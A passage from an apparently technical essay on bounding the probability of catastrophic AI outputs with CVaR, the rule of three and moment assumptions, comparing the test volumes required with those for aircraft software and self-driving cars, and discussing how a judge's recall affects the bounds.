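The difference can be large when ordinary outputs have small losses. Suppose that one output in a million has a loss of 1 and every other output has a loss of 0.01. The mean is about 0.01, which limits p only to about 1%. At α = 0.001, CVaR is about 0.011, which limits p to about 0.0011%, about 900 times lower. The CVaR limit is lower because it leaves out the small losses of the other 99.9% of outputs. If those losses were all 0, the two limits would be the same.

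This comparison assumes that the developer knows the mean and CVaR exactly. Limits calculated from test data include error terms, which can change which limit is lower. For the million zeros, the theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues limits p to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ when α is very close to 1, where CVaR is practically the mean. This is slightly lower than the limit from α = 0.001.

A limit on value-at-risk (VaR) is weaker than one on CVaR. If VaR at α = 0.001 is at most v, where v is below s, then at most one output in a thousand has a loss above v, so p is at most α. This allows a million catastrophes in a billion uses, 26 times as many as the CVaR certificate allows.

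Suppose a system has a loss of 1 on one output in 2,000 and a loss of 0 on the rest. At α = 0.001, its VaR is 0, the same as for a system that never fails, while its CVaR is 0.5. Reducing α to 0.0004 makes VaR jump to 1. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR, by contrast, changes continuously with α.

Bank regulators replaced VaR at α = 0.01 with expected shortfall (CVaR) at α = 0.025 for a related reason. According to the Basel Committee's *The market risk framework in brief* (2019), expected shortfall makes up for VaR's shortcomings in capturing extreme losses. Financial losses have no fixed maximum, so the size of a loss can partly offset its rarity. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 fills only 0.4% of a tail of 0.025, but if its loss is 100 times the average of the rest, it raises CVaR by about 40%. Capping the loss scale at 1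 limits this effect.

### From one use to a whole deployment

All these limits apply to one random use. If the uses are independent and each has the same catastrophe probability p, the probability of at least one catastrophe in M uses is

$$1-(1-p)^M$$

The term (1 − p)^M is the probability that every use avoids a catastrophe. When p is small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−Mp), so the result depends on the expected number of catastrophes, Mp. For M = 1,000,000,000:

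| p | Expected catastrophes | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 38,000 | Practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 63% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 | 1% |

At the limit in the running example, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 18,000 uses. If the developer defined the loss of a deployment as the worst loss in its billion uses, that loss would almost always be 1, even though the CVaR for a single use is at most 0.038. The certificate's own 5% failure probability does not accumulate with more uses, because they do not change whether the certificate is true for the model.

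Requests differ in how likely they are to produce a catastrophe, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take this into account. They define a request's elicitation probability, pᵢ, as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. The aggregate risk over n particular requests, with one answer to each, is then

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

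If the requests are drawn independently from one distribution, averaging over the draws gives the earlier formula, with p as the mean elicitation probability and M = n. But if a user repeats one dangerous request, the relevant probability is that request's own pᵢ, which may be far higher than p. If pᵢ = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) analyzes the probability that the riskiest of n requests has a chance of harm above a threshold. If a fraction f of all requests exceed the threshold and the n requests are independent, this probability is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

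Real uses may not be independent, since people copy each other's successful requests. The expected number of catastrophes is still Mp as long as p is the average probability per use, and the probability of at least one cannot exceed Mp. Dependence affects how catastrophes cluster. In an extreme case, all M uses might fail together with probability p and otherwise all succeed. The probability of at least one catastrophe would then be only p, but if one happened, all M would happen.

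US guidance for aircraft systems defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type, according to the encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1*. The current edition of the guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also includes a method for calculating an average probability per flight hour.

An AI developer can likewise work backward from a risk target for a whole deployment. To keep the probability of any catastrophe in M independent uses at or below a small value r, the per-use probability p must be no higher than about r/M. For a 1% chance over a billion uses, the limit on p is about 10⁻¹¹. With α = 0.001 and s = 1, a tail certificate would establish this only if its certified level were 10⁻⁸ or lower.

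## How many tests a useful limit needs

A tail of one in a thousand hides an event of one in a hundred million, and a developer can lower the tail fraction α without running more tests. But on a clean test record, the limit on the catastrophe probability p stays at about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ in the running example until α is so small that the bound gives no limit at all. Counting catastrophes directly gives a limit about thirteen times lower. Getting below that without further assumptions requires more tests, and for a billion uses it requires hundreds of billions of them.

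### Why a smaller tail fraction does not help

When every test loss is 0, only the additive term remains in the theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues. Since 27/5 is 5.4,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\frac{5.4\,K}{\alpha n}$$

This is the certified level c, and it grows as α shrinks. Converting it into a limit on p, with p ≤ αc/s and s = 1, multiplies it by α again:

$$p\;\le\;\alpha\cdot\frac{5.4\,K}{\alpha n}=\frac{5.4\,K}{n}$$

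The two factors of α cancel. The only α left is inside K, in the logarithm of the grid size N, where it makes almost no difference. For n = 1,000,000:

| α | Expected number of tests in the tail | Certified level c | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.0038 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.038 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 3.9 | None |

A smaller tail makes a catastrophe a larger share of the average loss, but it also contains fewer tests, and the two effects offset each other. In the last row, the limit on the average loss is 3.9, but no loss can exceed 1, so every system satisfies the limit, including one that produces a catastrophe on every use. With a million tests, c drops below 1 only if α is above about 0.00004, which is roughly the same as the limit on p itself.

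### Counting catastrophes directly

A developer who only wants to limit p does not need CVaR. The judge can simply mark each test output as catastrophic or not. If the tests are independent, all n of them avoid a catastrophe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

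Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it when a trial shows no case of a particular side effect. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers for small samples: 29 tests without a failure limit the failure rate to 0.1, 299 limit it to 0.01, and 2,995 limit it to 0.001. Making the limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

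In the running example, the rule limits p to 3 × 10⁻⁶. Over a billion uses, that allows 3,000 catastrophes, compared with 38,000 under the CVaR certificate. A single catastrophe among the million tests would have raised the limit to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

### Loose constants and the 1/n floor

The factor of thirteen comes from the theorem, not from the data. In the example, K is ln 30 + ln 40, or 3.4 + 3.7. The grid of tuning values adds the ln 30. The ln 40 would be ln 20, or 3.0, if the theorem did not split its 5% failure probability in two. The theorem then multiplies K by 5.4, a constant that comes from the inequalities in the proof. The inequality for a single fixed model, which has no grid, limits p to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, four times the limit from counting.

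A CVaR bound without this slack would give the same limit as the count. After a million tests with zero loss, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence that at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ of outputs have any positive loss. Since no loss exceeds 1, CVaR at α = 0.001 is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶/0.001 = 0.003, instead of 0.038. Multiplying this bound by α gives 3 × 10⁻⁶ again.

A better proof cannot lower the limit below 3/n. Suppose a method uses only the test losses, assumes nothing about their distribution, and reports a limit u below 3/n after a clean record. If a system's catastrophe probability is just above u and its other outputs all have a loss of 0, it produces a clean record with a probability of about (1 − u)ⁿ, which is more than 5%. The reported limit is false every time this happens, so the method does not have 95% confidence. With a million tests, a method that reported 10⁻⁶ after a clean record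 could be wrong 37% of the time, and one that reported 10⁻⁸ could be wrong 99% of the time.

This floor changes slowly with the confidence level. For a total failure probability of δ, it is about ln(1/δ)/n, which is 0.7/n at 50% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%.

To get below the floor, a developer needs information that ordinary tests do not provide, such as an assumption about the shape of the tail or a way to sample dangerous cases more often. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes another source for conventional software, a proof that rules out failure everywhere except in a region that receives a fraction w of the inputs. With that proof, n clean tests inside the region limit the overall failure probability to 3w/n. If w = 0.01, the developer needs a hundredth as many tests to reach the same limit, but the proof must cover the other 99% of inputs.

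### Choosing the model on the same tests

The rule of three assumes that the developer fixed the model before testing it. If the developer also used the tests to choose the model, the K in 5.4K/n includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and posterior weights. This term enters the proof through the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any function f of the model h,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\hat\rho}[f(h)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\hat\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho_0}\left[e^{f(h)}\right]$$

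In the proof, f measures how far the test results understate a model's risk. The last term averages over the prior, which does not depend on the tests, so standard inequalities can limit it. The divergence is the amount added to the bound for averaging over the posterior instead, which gives more weight to models that did well on the tests.

Choosing among 1,000 versions doubled the certified level in the earlier example, and it also doubles the limit on p, to 7.6 × 10⁻⁵. The limit from direct counting also rises, from 3/n to ln(20,000)/n, or about 9.9/n, because the developer has to divide the 5% failure probability among all 1,000 versions to cover them at once.

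Training a network on the test cases can add a much larger penalty to the bound, because the posterior may move far from the prior. If the divergence between them were 10,000, a million test results that were all zero would limit p only to about 5.4%. The developer can avoid the whole penalty by testing the final model on fresh cases.

### Tests for a billion uses

For a 99% chance of no catastrophe in a billion independent uses, p has to be about 10⁻¹¹ or lower. Setting 3/n equal to 10⁻¹¹ gives n = 300 billion tests without a catastrophe. The CVaR theorem would require about 4 trillion.

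| Accepted chance of at least one catastrophe in a billion uses | Highest p | Clean tests needed | Tests per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 billion | 4.3 |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 28 billion | 28 |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 300 billion | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion | 3,000 |

The last column is the same for a deployment of any size. For a small accepted chance r, p must be at most about r/M, so n must be at least 3M/r, or 3/r tests per use.

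Public safety tests of language models are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts limits the harm rate to 0.57%, and zero in 2,100, the largest set it reviews, limits it to 0.14%. It also calculates that a model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, 73% of the time. The million tests of the running example can also miss rarer failures, since a system with p = 10⁻⁸ would pass them 99% of the time.

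### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this limit long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing until the first failure would take 1,141,550 years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

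They also examined whether engineers could repair each fault when it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy could replace such long tests if engineers knew that the redundant programs failed independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each answer, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that engineers would have to run those long tests anyway to confirm independence at such low rates. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and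 found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

The same objection applies when an AI developer multiplies the failure rate of a model's refusals by the failure rate of an output filter. Without evidence that the two fail independently, the probability that both fail can be as high as the smaller of the two rates. *R-BED* uses this limit for dependent safeguards.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts in ignorance, the probability that a system will run for a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure, is

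$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A billion hours without a failure therefore give only an even chance of another billion without one. If we count tests and uses instead of hours, a million clean tests give about a 0.1% chance of a billion uses without a catastrophe. A 99% chance would take 99 billion clean tests, a third of the number from the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini expect the two approaches to agree to within about a factor of ten, unless the observer has very strong prior beliefs.

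They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and make the system arbitrarily worse. Engineers would need another long run without failure to trust the repaired version. The same applies to a developer who finetunes a model to remove a catastrophic output found in testing, because the earlier clean tests were of a different model.

Some regulators have responded by limiting how reliable a safety analysis may assume software to be. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that set the lowest failure rate an analysis could assume for critical software at one in 10,000 demands. Plant designers then had to provide separate safety mechanisms for the remaining risk.

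### Miles of driving

Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND. In 2013, American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

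A fleet that causes some deaths would need to drive much farther. If its true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, it would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, because Kalra and Paddock derived it from the exact formula for a record without failures.

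More frequent events are much easier to measure. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, now reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, by its own comparison. Its evidence includes hundreds of avoided injury crashes. An AI developer can't collect evidence about catastrophes in this way without letting some of them happen.

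### How far cheap tests help

An AI developer may reply that testing a language model needs no aircraft and no road, only computing time. Butler and Finelli considered faster testing in general and found that it can help a great deal. The average time until a test finds the first failure is about

$$\frac{RKt}{P}$$

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per unit of time in real use, t is the length of a mission, and P is the allowed failure probability per mission. With R at 0.1 seconds and the target of 10⁻⁹ for 10 hours, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing. A flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years.

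A popular assistant is more like the flight-control system because people use it constantly. Computers can run the tests in parallel, but each test takes about as much computing as a real use. At 300 tests per use, testing would take about 300 times as much computing as the whole deployment.

The number of tests is manageable for small deployments. A specialized tool with 10,000 expected uses would need 3 million tests. A billion uses would need 300 billion tests, which would cost $150 million at a twentieth of a cent per test. A large company could pay that, but it would have to pay again for each new version of the model.

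Cheap computing therefore makes it much easier to run enough tests, but somebody still has to judge the outputs. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. At ten seconds per output, one person would need about 95,000 years to read 300 billion of them. A model would have to do most of the judging, and even if it wrongly flagged only one output in a million, people would still have to check 300,000 outputs.

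The developer also needs the 300 billion requests to be independent and to resemble real use, which drawing repeatedly from a stored collection does not achieve. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) simulates testing by drawing repeatedly from 4,961 recorded sessions, which is valid because the simulation treats those sessions as the entire population. For a public assistant, a collection of 5,000 requests is only a sample of what people will ask. Even if the developer samples millions of answers to each request and finds no catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/5,000, or 0.06%, on the share of requests that reliably produce a catastrophe.

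## Losses with a maximum and harms without one

Even 300 billion clean tests would limit only how often an output reaches the top of the loss scale, not how much harm that output does. A developer can extend the scale to cover greater harms, but the certified level then grows by the same factor. If the loss has no maximum, no number of tests gives a finite limit unless the developer assumes something about the most severe outcomes, and that assumption may determine the answer before any testing.

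### What the top of the scale hides

A vicious insult can score close to 1 on a toxicity scale. If the same scale covers every kind of harm, instructions that lead to mass death can score no higher than 1. In a billion uses, the certificate in the running example allows up to 38,000 outputs with a loss of 1. It would hold whether these outputs were all insults or all instructions of that kind.

If outputs at the maximum loss occur with probability p and each does harm H, they add p × H to the expected harm per use. The certificate limits p to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ but does not limit H. Capping the loss therefore brings back the weakness of value-at-risk, because the bound limits how often harm reaches the top of the scale but not how severe that harm is.

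### A wider scale

The obvious remedy is to measure loss in units of ordinary harm, such as one insult, and to let the scale run as high as necessary. Suppose a catastrophe counts as 1,000,000 ordinary harms. The theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues needs losses from 0 to 1, so the developer divides every loss by B = 1,000,000, applies the theorem, and multiplies the result by B. With zero loss on every test, the certified level is

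$$c=\frac{27BK}{5\alpha n}\approx 1{,}000{,}000\times 0.038=38{,}000$$

The certificate now guarantees only that the worst 0.1% of outputs each do, on average, no more damage than about 38,000 ordinary harms. The developer would need about a trillion tests to bring that limit back to near 0.04 on the new scale.

With s = 1,000,000, the limit on the rate of catastrophes, αc/s, is still 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, because c and s have grown by the same factor. But the certificate is now useless for milder outputs, since a system that causes one ordinary harm on every use has a CVaR of 1, far below the certified limit of 38,000. A developer who cares about both kinds of output needs a separate limit for each.

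A logarithmic scale keeps the numbers small, but the average score no longer tracks the average harm. Suppose a score of 0.1 stands for ten ordinary harms, 0.2 for a hundred, and so on up to 1 for ten billion. Ten outputs that each score 0.1 have the same average score as one that scores 1 and nine that score 0, but the second group does about a hundred million times as much harm.

### Why no method works without a maximum

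Suppose the developer gives up the cap altogether. A method takes n test losses, assumes only that losses are never negative, and reports an upper limit on CVaR that it claims is correct with 95% confidence for every possible system. After a record of zeros it reports some finite number u. The following steps produce a system for which the claim is false:

1. Start with a harmless system and add one catastrophic event. With probability q = 0.05/n, an output has a loss of s. Otherwise its loss is 0.
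2. All n tests miss the event with probability (1 − 0.05/n)ⁿ, which is about 95%. The record then contains only zeros, and the method reports u.
3. If q is below α, the dilution formula gives a true CVaR of qs/α, or 0.05s/(αn).
4. Choose any s greater than 20αnu. The true CVaR is then above u, and the reported limit is wrong about 95% of the time.

In the running example, q is 5 × 10⁻⁸ and αn is 1,000, so s has to exceed 20,000u. For u = 0.038, a loss of about 770, or 770 times the top of the old scale, would make the certificate false if it occurred at a rate of one in 20 million uses. A million tests would probably not reveal it.

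The argument works for any starting system, not just one with zeros, and q can be arbitrarily small because s can grow to offset this. A method with true 95% confidence must therefore report an infinite limit at least 95% of the time, even for a system that never does any harm. A developer could do as well without running any tests, by reporting infinity 95% of the time and zero otherwise.

*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves the general theorem, which is about means. It applies to a family of distributions that have finite means, cover every possible value of the mean, and include all mixtures of their members. For any bounded quantity computed from the sample, such as the probability of announcing "the mean is below 10", the highest expected value is the same among distributions with a mean of 5 as among those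 with a mean of 5,000. The lowest expected value is also the same. The data therefore cannot reliably separate the two cases, even for someone who knows that one of them is true. The theorem also covers procedures that decide after each observation whether to continue, so testing until the results look convincing does not help.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) restates the result for confidence intervals. An interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean has infinite expected length. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) gives a version for non-negative losses, which rules out a useful upper limit on their mean. CVaR is never below the mean, so a finite upper limit on CVaR would also limit the mean, and the theorem rules out both.

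This can happen even when the largest possible loss is finite, if the statistician does not know it. The appendix to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) describes an event with probability τ and value v/τ, which adds v to the mean however small τ is. For example, a loss of ten million with a probability of one in a million adds 10 to the mean loss, and so does a loss of ten billion with a probability of one in a billion.

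Tests can show that a system is dangerous without any knowledge of its tail, but they cannot show in the same way that it is safe. If the test losses average A, Markov's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true mean is at least A/20, assuming only that losses are never negative, but that assumption alone gives no upper bound on the true mean.

### Assuming a light tail

*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists what methods for estimating a mean usually assume: a known maximum, a known limit on the variance, or a condition on the tail or moments. Mhammedi and colleagues use tail conditions to extend their results to losses with no maximum. A loss Z is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number η,

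$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\eta(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z])}\right]\le e^{\eta^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Roughly, large losses must be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For such losses, Mhammedi and colleagues prove that CVaR exceeds its empirical value by at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

plus a term that is negligible when every test loss is 0. In the running example this comes to about 3σ. They conjecture that α could move inside the square root, which would reduce the figure to about 0.09σ.

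What the assumption implies about catastrophes follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula. An event with probability p has an average loss of at most

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$$

If σ is one ordinary harm, the probability of a catastrophe equal to 1,000,000 ordinary harms must have more than 200 billion zeros after the decimal point. The developer would have excluded such a catastrophe by choosing that σ. To allow one every hundred million uses, σ has to be at least about 165,000 ordinary harms.

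The rule of three then gives a much tighter limit than 3σ. At most 3 × 10⁻⁶ of outputs have any loss, and under the light-tail assumption their average loss is at most about 5σ. These outputs make up at most 0.003 of the tail, so CVaR is at most 0.015σ, or about 2,500 ordinary harms for σ = 165,000. The same calculation with a known maximum loss of 1,000,000 gives 3,000, so the light-tail assumption limits CVaR about as much as that maximum would.

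Sub-exponential losses satisfy the condition only for η between −1/b and 1/b, where b is a second parameter, so their tails can be heavier. When an event's probability falls tenfold, its average loss can rise by about 2.3b. This is still a strong restriction, because an event a thousand times rarer can have an average loss only about 6.9b higher.

The tests cannot supply σ, because the sample standard deviation of a record of zeros is 0. More data would not help, because Bahadur and Savage's argument also applies to the variance. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, goes through the proof that no procedure gives an upper limit on the variance that holds with even a small fixed probability for every distribution in the family. Extreme value theory does not help either, because it infers the shape of a tail from moderately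 large losses, and a record of zeros contains none.

### Assuming a finite moment

A weaker assumption is that the mean of some power of the loss stays below a known number. Suppose E[Z²] ≤ v². Catastrophes with a loss of at least s contribute at least ps² to E[Z²], so

$$p\;\le\;\frac{v^2}{s^2}$$

The choice of v sets this limit before anyone runs a test. With v = 1 and s = 1,000,000, the limit is p ≤ 10⁻¹², ten times lower than the rate needed for a 99% chance of no catastrophe in a billion uses. A developer who wants to allow for p = 10⁻⁸ must set v to at least 100.

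A clean test record can be added to this assumption. If at most 3/n of outputs have a positive loss, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the mean loss to v√(3/n), and therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\frac{v}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{3}{n}}$$

For v = 100 in the running example, CVaR is at most 173 ordinary harms. Converting this into a limit on p gives

$$p\;\le\;\frac{\alpha c}{s}=\frac{v}{s}\sqrt{\frac{3}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{v^2}{s^2}\times\frac{3}{n}}$$

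The result is the geometric mean of the limit from the assumption, v²/s², and the limit from counting, 3/n. It always lies between them, so using CVaR never gives a tighter limit than the smaller of the two. With v = 100, the result is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is looser than the 10⁻⁸ from the assumption alone.

The table compares the assumptions for a catastrophe with p = 10⁻⁸ and s = 1,000,000, after a million clean tests. Each parameter has the smallest value that allows such a catastrophe. If the system had no other losses, its true CVaR would be 10.

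| Assumption | Parameter | Limit on CVaR | Limit on p from that CVaR | Limit on p before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known maximum | B = 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | None |
| Sub-Gaussian loss | σ = 165,000 | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | About 10⁻⁸ |
| Limited second moment | v = 100 | 173 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

Mulumudi and colleagues allow even heavier tails. They assume E[Z^(1+λ)] ≤ M for some λ between 0 and 1, which permits an infinite variance. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error in CVaR is then

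$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,M^{1/(1+\lambda)}\,n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

At λ = 1 this matches the clean-record formula above. Extra tests help less as λ falls. Halving the error takes four times as many tests at λ = 1, eight times at λ = 0.5 and 2,048 times at λ = 0.1. Mulumudi and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case without stronger assumptions.

The proof technique of Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, makes it easy to see which part of such a bound comes from data. They build on a method by Alquier that splits each loss at a threshold B. The part up to B has a maximum, so test results can limit its mean. For the excess above B, the bound relies on an assumed limit m on the kth moment, E[Zᵏ]:

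$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Z-B)_+\right]\le\frac{m}{(k-1)B^{k-1}}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on test results, so for k = 2, m = 10,000 and B = 100,000, the limit on the excess is 0.1 ordinary harms per use however many tests are run. A larger B shrinks this term but makes the part below the threshold harder to estimate. With the best choice of B, the error falls as n^(−(k−1)/k), which is 1/√n at k = 2 and approaches 1/n when all moments are finite and the loss has a maximum.

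*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* instead assumes a limit on the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which also makes a finite bound possible. If a system causes a catastrophe with loss s with probability p, and has a loss of 0 otherwise, its coefficient of variation is about 1/√p. Limiting the coefficient to 500 therefore means assuming that p is either 0 or at least about 4 × 10⁻⁶. A million tests would probably catch such a catastrophe, but only because the assumption excludes any rarer one.

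### Truncation and medians

Statisticians have good reasons to limit the influence of extreme observations. With heavy tails, one huge loss can dominate an estimate, and a second sample of the same size may give a very different one. Mulumudi and colleagues construct an example with two models in which changing a single test result can reverse the choice between them, even though one model truly has the lower CVaR. The probability of drawing such a sample falls only as a power of the sample size n.

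Truncation replaces every loss above a threshold with the threshold. Mulumudi and colleagues set the threshold at (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)). With a second moment of 10,000 and a million tests, it is 100,000. Suppose one test produces a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000 and the rest have a loss of 0. At α = 0.001, the ordinary empirical CVaR is 1,000, and the truncated one is 100.

Whether the truncated or untruncated estimate is closer to the truth depends on the rate of catastrophes. At p = 10⁻⁸, the true CVaR is 10 and the sample was unlucky, so truncation removes most of the error. At p = 10⁻⁶, the true CVaR is 1,000, and the truncated estimate misses nine tenths of it. This second system violates the moment assumption, since its second moment is 1,000,000 instead of 10,000. Truncation therefore improves the estimate when the assumption holds, but can make it far too low when catastrophes are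 more common than the developer assumed. A sample with exactly one catastrophe is about 37 times as probable under the second system as under the first, which is a good reason to doubt the assumption.

Median-of-means estimators divide the tests into blocks, average each block, and take the median of the averages. With 100 blocks of 10,000 tests, a single catastrophe raises its block's average to 100 and leaves the other 99 averages at 0. The median stays at 0 until about half the blocks contain a catastrophe. Mulumudi and colleagues combine this method with truncation to estimate CVaR when some of the data may be corrupt.

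The estimator works well if the extreme score is a mistake. A judge might misread a chemistry lesson as a weapon recipe, and one such error should not decide whether a model is safe. The theory also adds an allowance for corrupt data to the error bound. With a second moment of 10,000 and one corrupt result in a million, the allowance is about 100 ordinary harms at α = 0.001, apart from constants. The estimate can therefore be 0 while the upper limit is well above it, and a developer who publishes only the estimate leaves out the part that covers catastrophes. The statistics don't show whether an extreme score is a scoring error or a real catastrophe, so someone has to read the output.

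### Caps that something enforces

Harm could be given a maximum of about 8 billion deaths, the number of people alive, and the theorem would then apply. But after a million clean tests, it would guarantee only that the worst thousandth of outputs cause an average of at most about 300 million deaths each, a limit that is correct but too high to be useful.

Some systems have much lower caps. Suppose an assistant makes purchases, and the bank refuses any payment that would bring the total for one request above $500. After a million tests without a loss, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3,000 losing requests in a billion, on average, so the expected loss is at most $1.5 million. A company could plan around that figure, and calculating it requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

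The cap has to come from a mechanism that the model cannot change. An instruction to spend no more than $500 is not enough, because whether the model follows it is part of the behavior under test. The cap must apply to the total spending that one request can trigger, or the model could exceed it with several smaller payments. It also limits only the money spent, and a $400 purchase of the wrong chemical can do far more than $400 of harm.

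Insurance raises a similar problem. A policy that pays at most $10 million gives the insurer's loss a legally enforceable maximum, but the harm can be larger, and the rest falls on the developer or the victims. An insurer can therefore use a bounded loss for its own accounts, but a regulator who relied on the same figure would leave out the most severe part of the harm, which is everything above $10 million.

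A maximum taken from past data, like the one Yeh and colleagues used for their battery, does not count as a cap in this sense. Bahadur and Savage's argument applies to the largest possible loss as well as to the variance, so the data alone could not justify using that maximum, though limits on the battery's capacity and on electricity prices could. Once the assistant has sent a text that anyone can copy and act on, it is hard to name a mechanism that would limit the harm.

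## Whether the loss recognizes a catastrophe

A tail bound limits the losses a judge assigns, not the harm the outputs do. If the judge gives a catastrophic output a loss of 0, that output counts as harmless in every formula so far. If the judge sometimes gives harmless outputs the maximum loss, running more tests eventually stops lowering the limit on the catastrophe probability p. Recent studies have found many such false alarms and few misses, but they searched much less thoroughly for misses.

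### Missed catastrophes

Call an output flagged if the judge gives it a loss of 1. The judge's recall, r, is the share of catastrophic outputs that it flags. A system that produces catastrophes with probability p produces flagged catastrophes with probability rp, and the total rate of flagged outputs is at least that high. If tests limit the total rate to q, then rp ≤ q, and

$$p\;\le\;\frac{q}{r}$$

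In the running example, the rule of three gives q = 3 × 10⁻⁶ after a million clean tests.

| Recall r | Limit on p | Catastrophes allowed in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3% | 30 million |
| 0 | None | A billion |

A judge that misses one catastrophe in ten hardly changes the limit. A developer who knows that the judge catches only 1% of catastrophes can compensate by running a hundred times as many tests, but no number of tests helps if the judge catches none.

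Recall also depends on which catastrophes the system produces. Suppose a judge flags 99% of weapon instructions but misses all deliberately sabotaged code. If the system's catastrophes are split evenly between the two, r is about 0.5. If 999 in 1,000 are sabotaged code, r is about 0.001, and the limit on p rises to 0.3%, or three million catastrophes in a billion uses. A developer who has never seen the system produce a catastrophe does not know the mix of kinds.

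### Measuring recall without catastrophes

To measure r, a developer has to run the judge on outputs known to be catastrophic and count how many it flags. Ordinary test data will probably contain no such outputs. In that case, a judge that gave every output a loss of 0 would produce the same million zeros as a perfect judge. It would also agree with careful human readers on practically every output, so a high rate of agreement is not evidence of high recall.

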